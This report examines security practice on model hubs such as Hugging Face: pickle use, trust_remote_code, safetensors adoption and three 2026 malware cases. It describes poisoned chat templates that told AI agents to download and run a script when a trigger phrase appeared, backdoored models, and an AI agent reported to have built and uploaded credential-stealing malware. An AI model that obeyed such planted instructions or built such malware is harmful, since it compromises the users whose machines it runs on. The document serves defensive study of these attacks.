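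PyTorch Hub tells users in its documentation that models are programs, and its loading function can prompt for confirmation before running code from an unfamiliar repository. ModelScope warned about `trust_remote_code` only after the download. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented warnings at OpenCSG or OpenMMLab, though OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions. None of the five hubs isolated custom code from the rest of the user's computer.

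A warning gives a developer a reason to stop and read the code, but hub records don't show whether anyone does. The insecure code on Hugging Face is evidence of how publishers write their files, not of how users respond to warnings.

### Security habits on Kaggle

NVIDIA's AI security team analysed about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. People ran this code while experimenting between April 2020 and August 2023.

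The team found almost 5,000 direct imports of pickle and only nine of ONNX, a safer format for sharing models. It also found more than 45,000 cases of programs loading a pickle file through another library, such as NumPy or pandas. Developers had left more than 140 working passwords and access keys in their code, including keys for OpenAI and Amazon's cloud service.

These numbers show that pickle was common on Kaggle, but they don't show that people were opening strangers' models. A competitor may save their own data as a pickle and load it again later, which is quite safe. ONNX is a poor comparison because it can't store most of the things people put in pickles. Kaggle also keeps many versions of the same notebook, so the counts can't be converted into a share of developers.

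The team found no code that loaded stored objects or models from sources that would be easy to hijack or alter in transit. None of the web addresses in the code were on Google's list of dangerous sites.

Kaggle also runs each program in a temporary environment, separate from the developer's own machine. Carelessness does less harm there, and competitors who want a high score have little reason to slow down. The NVIDIA team worries that people take the habits they form on Kaggle to work. It found the same kinds of problem in more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning repositories on GitHub. That finding is consistent with the team's worry, but it doesn't show that the habits came from Kaggle.

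### The move from pickle to safetensors

Choosing safetensors is one of the easiest precautions because it doesn't require reading any code. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), Casey, Damian and colleagues studied how publishers responded to the format after Hugging Face released it in September 2022. They followed 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and still active in 2024.

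Publishers mostly switched to safetensors by accepting conversions that Hugging Face's automatic tool had prepared. These made up 95.7% of the 418 commits that added safetensors files. Of the converted repositories, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files, so users with older software could still load the pickle version.

By August 2024, publishers had accepted 13.9% of the tool's 43,596 proposed conversions on the hub, and 83.5% were still open. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many proposals probably reached owners who hadn't asked for one or no longer maintained the model. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% for proposals made in 2023 to 30.6% for those made in 2024.

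Casey and colleagues read the 27 proposals that had at least two comments from people. A major concern was whether the converted model still worked, and some users reported files that crashed or gave worse results. One developer, asked why anyone should use safetensors, replied that the point was faster loading more than "precaution". People in the surveys and interviews also reported testing performance much more often than checking for attacks. The comments on the proposals suggest that a safer format can spread among people who don't care much about safety.

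*PickleBall* (2025) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In 2025, those offering only pickle models had more than 400 million combined monthly downloads, and those offering pickle alongside another format had 1.7 billion. The download counts for the second group don't show which format users loaded.

Pickle is now the exception among popular new repositories. *DITTO* examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). Some of these models came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month, so a developer who trusts well-known publishers will still come across pickle.

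Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in these repositories. It labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A developer who took every "caution" label seriously would have to investigate about a third of the files, and *DITTO* doesn't report how many developers do this.

### Old versions of Keras

Users who rely on a security setting also need a software version in which it works. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras downloads from 5 to 26 March 2025, the three weeks after version 3.9.0 fixed the first flaw they had found in safe mode.

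Version 3.9.0 was the most downloaded. The next two, both from 2023, were 2.15.0, with 1.1 million downloads, and 2.13.1, with 900,000. No other version in the 3 series passed 500,000.

The researchers say this suggests slow adoption but doesn't prove it. Three weeks is a short time, and a project may need an old version because its other software doesn't work with a newer one. Automated systems that reinstall the same software for every test can also add thousands of downloads without anyone making a decision. Still, someone who set `safe_mode=True` and felt comfortable loading a stranger's model could easily have been using a version without the fix.

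### Which survey answers the records can test

Public code doesn't show whether a developer read a model's files before running it. Searches of public code, such as Nguyen and colleagues', also tend to miss the most effective reviewers, because a developer who finds something suspicious in a modeling file and chooses another model has no reason to keep the first model's name in the program.

Public repositories include student exercises and abandoned experiments, but they also leave out private company code, so they can't show how common checks are inside companies. A company may scan every model and let its staff download only from an approved internal collection, as NVIDIA recommends, or it may hold a lot of customer data and have no checks.

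Some claims from questionnaires are nevertheless testable:

- **"I never run remote code."** A search of the person's public projects for `trust_remote_code=True` could contradict this, although a clean result wouldn't prove it.
- **"I use a scanner."** A scanner that runs automatically often leaves a settings file in the project. Counting these files would give a minimum, since people can also run a scanner by hand. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 8.2% said they used one.
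- **"I keep the safe settings on."** The loading call shows whether someone turned a setting off. If the call doesn't mention it, the software version usually determines whether it is on, and many projects record their versions.
- **"I use third-party models."** The names of the models are often in the code.

The list does not include "I manually examine the code", the most relevant answer here. Pinned revisions are the closest available record, but they would show only how many developers could be sure that any code they had read is the code that runs.

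A stronger test would ask developers how they review models and then, with their permission, check their answers against the projects they have published. Hamer and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked Rust developers' memories against GitHub. A developer who claims to read all model code might have 20 programs that run the newest version of code uploaded by strangers. They could have read the code when they wrote each program, but that would not protect them from later changes.

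## What the gap between caution and practice means for supply-chain security

Users who don't read model code depend on somebody else to find an attack. In three cases from 2026, a security company or an independent researcher found the attack. All three were supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through components that other people made, and users could have read at least part of each attack before it did any harm.

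### Three attacks on Hugging Face users

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an imitation, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, then climbed Hugging Face's trending list. It reached first place with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the AI security company that discovered the attack, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

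The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but told users to run `start.bat` or `loader.py`. The Python script began with decoy code that imitated model training. It then called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, which sounds like a security check. The function decoded a hidden web address, fetched a command from it and passed the command to PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. Windows users ended up with a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

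Anyone who opened `loader.py` had a fair chance of noticing the problem, because the code fetched commands from a public text-sharing site, which a model has no need to do. In its report, HiddenLayer doesn't mention any user who noticed. The company identified the code on 7 May and told Hugging Face, which removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded 13 days earlier with a nearly identical loader.

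The second attack used GGUF, a common file format for running language models on personal computers. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

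An account called Mir2k had published two of them. At the end of each file, after the model's numbers, it had hidden a program for controlling a Windows computer remotely. Software that loads the model never reads that part, so at first the program did nothing. On 26 November, the account changed both chat templates so that the model began every answer with a line of PowerShell. A user who copied and ran that line would unpack and start the hidden program.

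The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents, which can carry out actions on a user's computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), if a user's message contained the words "What is", the template instructed the agent to download and run a script.

Accounts differ on how long Mir2k's models were online. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November, but Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives 22 and 24 November. The first model had been available for between four and 12 days when Düzgün found it. Before the templates changed, a user who read them would have found little. The hidden program took up only about the last 11 MB of a much larger file.

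The third attack used `trust_remote_code`. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog. On 24 November, a new account published a fake Llama model with Python files that stole passwords and access keys. Two pickle files contained the same code. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built and uploaded the model, partly because the agent tested it on itself and published its own keys.

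Five hours later, the account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. The attacker's files included `configuration_evil.py` and `modeling_evil.py`, so a glance at the file list should have been enough to raise suspicion, but a more careful attacker would choose less obvious names.

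These cases can't show how often inspection protects people, because security companies publicise their discoveries and users who quietly choose another model don't.

### How many users it takes to find an attack

The earlier example of a popular model, whose careful users protect the rest, follows a general formula. Let r be the share of users who inspect a model and d the chance that an inspection finds the problem. A randomly chosen user then finds it with probability rd. If users act independently, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − rd)^n, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − rd)^n.

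Suppose that 10% of users inspect the model closely, and that d is 1 in 28, the rate at which Briglia and colleagues' participants found planted backdoors after a warning. The 10% is lower than the survey figures, which may include people who only skim. The chance that at least one user finds the backdoor is then about 30% with 100 users and 97% with 1,000. On average, it takes 280 users before one finds it. The table shows results for other assumptions.

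| Users who inspect | Success rate of an inspection | Found within 100 users | Found within 1,000 users | Average users until the first find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 28 | 4% | 30% | 2,800 |
| 10% | 1 in 28 | 30% | 97% | 280 |
| 35% | 1 in 28 | 72% | over 99% | 80 |
| 100% | 1 in 28 | 97% | over 99% | 28 |
| 10% | 1 in 2 | 99% | over 99% | 20 |

The last row may be more accurate for a crude payload, such as the one in `loader.py`. The other rows apply to well-hidden backdoors. Even if every user inspected the model, an average of 27 people would miss such a backdoor before anyone found it.

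For a model with a million users, 280 is a small fraction, and nearly everyone else is protected once an early user finds the backdoor. But an attacker may be targeting only one company. If five of its employees download the model, the chance that any of them finds the backdoor is less than 2%.

The figure of 1 in 28 is also very uncertain. If the 28 chances are treated as independent, the 95% interval for d is 0.6% to 18%. With 10% of users inspecting, the average number of users needed for a first find could be anywhere from about 56 to 1,600.

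The formula is probably too optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose that ordinary users cannot spot half of all backdoors and that an inspection has a 1 in 14 chance of finding any of the others. The average success rate is still 1 in 28, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 users finds a given backdoor falls from 97% to 50%, and adding more users barely raises it. Briglia and colleagues' results are consistent with this pattern, but their sample is too small to establish it.

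People who find a problem may also not report it. Someone with a vague doubt about a line of code can use a different model instead of reporting it. If only one in four finders reports the problem, the average number of users before the first report rises to 1,120, and the chance of a report within 1,000 users drops to 59%.

Publicly reporting malicious models doesn't immediately stop people from downloading them. The five malicious GGUF models had 2,428 downloads when Düzgün published his findings on 27 November. The count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed them all two days later, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*. Some of the 379 extra downloads may have come from researchers studying the files.

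The formula also assumes that everyone receives the same files. Mir2k's early users could have read the chat template carefully and correctly reported that it was harmless. The attacker then replaced the template, so their reviews would have given later users false confidence.

A user also cannot work out n from a download count, because downloads can be faked. The imitation of OpenAI's model had 244,000 downloads, but the attacker had probably faked most of them, and a fake download does not add a person who might read the code. With 244,000 real users, according to the formula, at least one would almost certainly have discovered the malicious code.

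### Measures that don't depend on every user

The table below compares how seven measures would have affected the three attacks. The row on hub scanning records what happened, and the other entries are inferences from how the attacks worked.

| Measure | Imitation of OpenAI's model | Mir2k's models | Fake Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer defaults | No effect, because users ran a script themselves | No effect | Block it unless the user turns on `trust_remote_code` |
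| Restricted formats | No effect | Keep out the hidden program, but not the template | Block only the pickle files |
| Hub scanning | Didn't keep it off the trending list | Didn't stop the uploads | No warning on the account's second model |
| Pinned versions | No effect | Keep out the changed template | No effect |
| Signed models | Help users who look for OpenAI's signature | No effect | No effect |
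| Isolated execution | Limits the theft | No effect if the user runs the command elsewhere | Limits the theft if network access is also limited |
| Approval lists | Probably keep it out | Probably keep them out | Probably keep it out |

PyTorch used to open pickle files without restrictions unless the user set `weights_only=True`. Since version 2.6, that setting has been the default. ThreatRoundup reports that it blocks both pickle files in the fake Llama model, even for users who have never heard of it. It doesn't affect the model's Python files, which `trust_remote_code` controls. A safer default also doesn't protect people who stay on an older version of the software, as many Keras users seem to do.

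A safe default also has to be enforced correctly. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had flaws that let a publisher's code run even with `trust_remote_code` off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the library fetched a model in two steps but checked only the settings it received in the first. In one version of the attack, the publisher changed the settings in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the steps. An attacker could briefly change a popular model this way, then change it back, and run code on the computers of people who were downloading it at the time.

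Hugging Face fixed these flaws on 1 May 2026 by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Diffusers had more than 8.1 million downloads in July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026). A similar flaw in transformers affected people who had also installed the kernels package. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports an estimated 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions over six months.

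Safetensors, a restricted format, blocks pickle payloads. Its loader also rejects any file with gaps between the model's numbers or extra data after them, so an attacker can't hide a program at the end, as Mir2k did. But Düzgün points out that safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate file, so an attacker could still poison the template. The format also doesn't prevent backdoors in the weights or the architecture.

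Even the process of converting models has been vulnerable. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an older demonstration by HiddenLayer of how to impersonate the bot that converts models to safetensors. An attacker could have used the bot's identity to propose altered files to other people's repositories.

Restricted formats are now the norm among popular new repositories, and Faisal counts 226,310 GGUF repositories, about 7% of the hub.

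Scanning a model on the hub can protect everyone who hasn't yet downloaded it, and Hugging Face already scans every upload. Scanners work best against payloads they recognise in files they can read. In March 2026, an attacker uploaded a fake Qwen2 model that gave them remote access to the victim's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that every scanner on the hub missed it, although the malicious command was in plain text. The attacker had packed the model in an older type of archive that PyTorch could open but the scanners couldn't.

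Düzgün checked the entire hub for an attack that its own scanners had let through, which suggests that wider scanning is practical, although he knew what to look for. One of Mir2k's files had about half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program, so a scanner that reads only the last few kilobytes would miss the program.

The hub's response to a warning also matters. When JFrog flagged about 100 models in its earlier research, Hugging Face usually labelled suspicious models but left them online. In the 2026 cases, it removed or disabled them, sometimes within hours.

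Pinning a model to a specific version protects against a publisher who changes the model later, or an attacker who takes over the publisher's account. A user who had pinned one of Mir2k's models before 26 November would have kept the old template, but would also have kept the hidden program. Pinning should also close the 0.3-second gap in Diffusers, because both steps would fetch the same version.

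Pinning a model to one version can't help if that version is already malicious, or if its code fetches something new each time it runs. The attacker who imitated OpenAI's model could change the command on the text-sharing site without touching the repository. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place until someone chooses a newer version. The number of developers who pin models is unknown.

A publisher can digitally sign a model's files with a private key. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the files. This protects against tampering during download or in a local copy. It may also stop someone who takes over the publisher's account, if the signing key is stored elsewhere.

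But a signature only identifies the signer. The people behind Open-OSS could have signed their files, and the signature would have proved that the files came from Open-OSS. A stolen key or a compromised build system can also produce valid signatures on malicious files. Attackers have already turned trusted AI software against its users. Briglia and colleagues cite the recent compromise of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to different language models. There is little public evidence on how many publishers sign their models or how many users check the signatures.

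**Isolated execution.** A user can run a model in a sandbox or on a separate machine that holds no passwords or private files. This limits the damage from a payload that every other measure missed. In Infosecurity Magazine, Jeremy Powell, security chief at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends "unglamorous" defences such as controlling outgoing connections, dividing up networks and managing passwords properly.

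A network rule that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would not have stopped the fake Llama model from sending stolen data to a repository there. ThreatRoundup advises allowing servers to download from Hugging Face but not to upload to it. The model's code also searched the container it was running in for passwords and keys, which many companies store there.

Running a model once in isolation is a poor way to test it. The imitation of OpenAI's model installed a program that checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. A user who tested the model there might see nothing suspicious, conclude that it was safe and move it to an ordinary laptop. Isolation also doesn't correct the answers of a model with a backdoor. The hubs don't isolate a model's code, so users have to do this themselves, and it is unclear how many do.

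A company can keep an approval list and let its staff load only models that someone has already reviewed. One careful review can protect hundreds of employees. An unknown account's copy of a famous model would probably not make the list. The list should name exact versions, because otherwise someone who hijacked a publisher's account could change a model after it was approved.

Reviewers also have to check the code in a repository, not just the weights. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* notes that checking the weights alone would have missed the malicious code in the fake repository. It is not known how many companies keep such lists.

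### Who should do the checking

Hugging Face and ThreatRoundup both tell users to read a model's code before turning on `trust_remote_code`. Supporters of this approach can point out that technical protections keep failing. While the Diffusers flaws were open, the developers advised users who couldn't update to load files only from trusted sources that someone had audited, which meant relying on human review again.

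Users can also stop attacks that software defaults can't. No setting in a loading function protects a person who downloads `start.bat` and double-clicks it, or who pastes a command from a chatbot into PowerShell. People who have learned to be suspicious of both can avoid these attacks on any website.

Training can teach users to do a two-minute search for code that starts programs or contacts servers, rather than read every line. Under the assumptions used earlier for a two-hour reading, this search costs $2.50 of a user's time. If one model in 10,000 is malicious and the search exposes a quarter of attacks, preventing one attack costs $100,000, compared with $3 million for full readings. For unknown accounts, where perhaps one model in 100 is malicious, preventing an attack with the quick search costs $1,000. These figures are invented, but the search would have to be much less effective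 than assumed here before full readings cost less per attack prevented.

One argument for changing the design is that an attack can reach many people before anyone who inspects the code finds it. Even if training more than tripled the share of users who inspect code, from 10% to 35%, a well-hidden backdoor would still reach an average of 80 users before someone found it, down from 280. A default that blocks the attack would protect every user, including the first.

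Siddiq and colleagues lean towards this side and call for safer infrastructure. They consider manual review of a whole hub impractical, since it receives thousands of models a day, and automated scanning insufficient. Changing the design has drawbacks too. Researchers who invent an architecture need some way to share its code, and if the rules are too strict, users will switch them off or get their models elsewhere. People who trust a setting may also stop looking for the attacks it doesn't cover.

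A hub could employ people to read the code so that each user doesn't have to. They would only need to read repositories with custom code. Hugging Face gained 4,898 of these in April 2025. At two hours each, reading them would take about 9,800 hours, or a month's work for about 65 full-time employees. Reviewing later updates would take more people, and covering only popular models would take fewer. This would be expensive but possible for a large company, and the reviewers would see enough code to become better at the job than an occasional reader.

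For crude payloads, the case for safe defaults and isolation is much stronger than the case for training everyone to read code, because these measures can block or contain an attack that nobody recognises. Teaching users not to run loose scripts or pasted commands is still worthwhile, because the software doesn't protect against those.

A model with an architectural backdoor can have a valid signature, use safetensors and stay inside its sandbox, and still give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. Most users can't find the backdoor by reading the code either, so detection is left to specialists, who would need time to study the code and a way to publish exactly which version they had checked.
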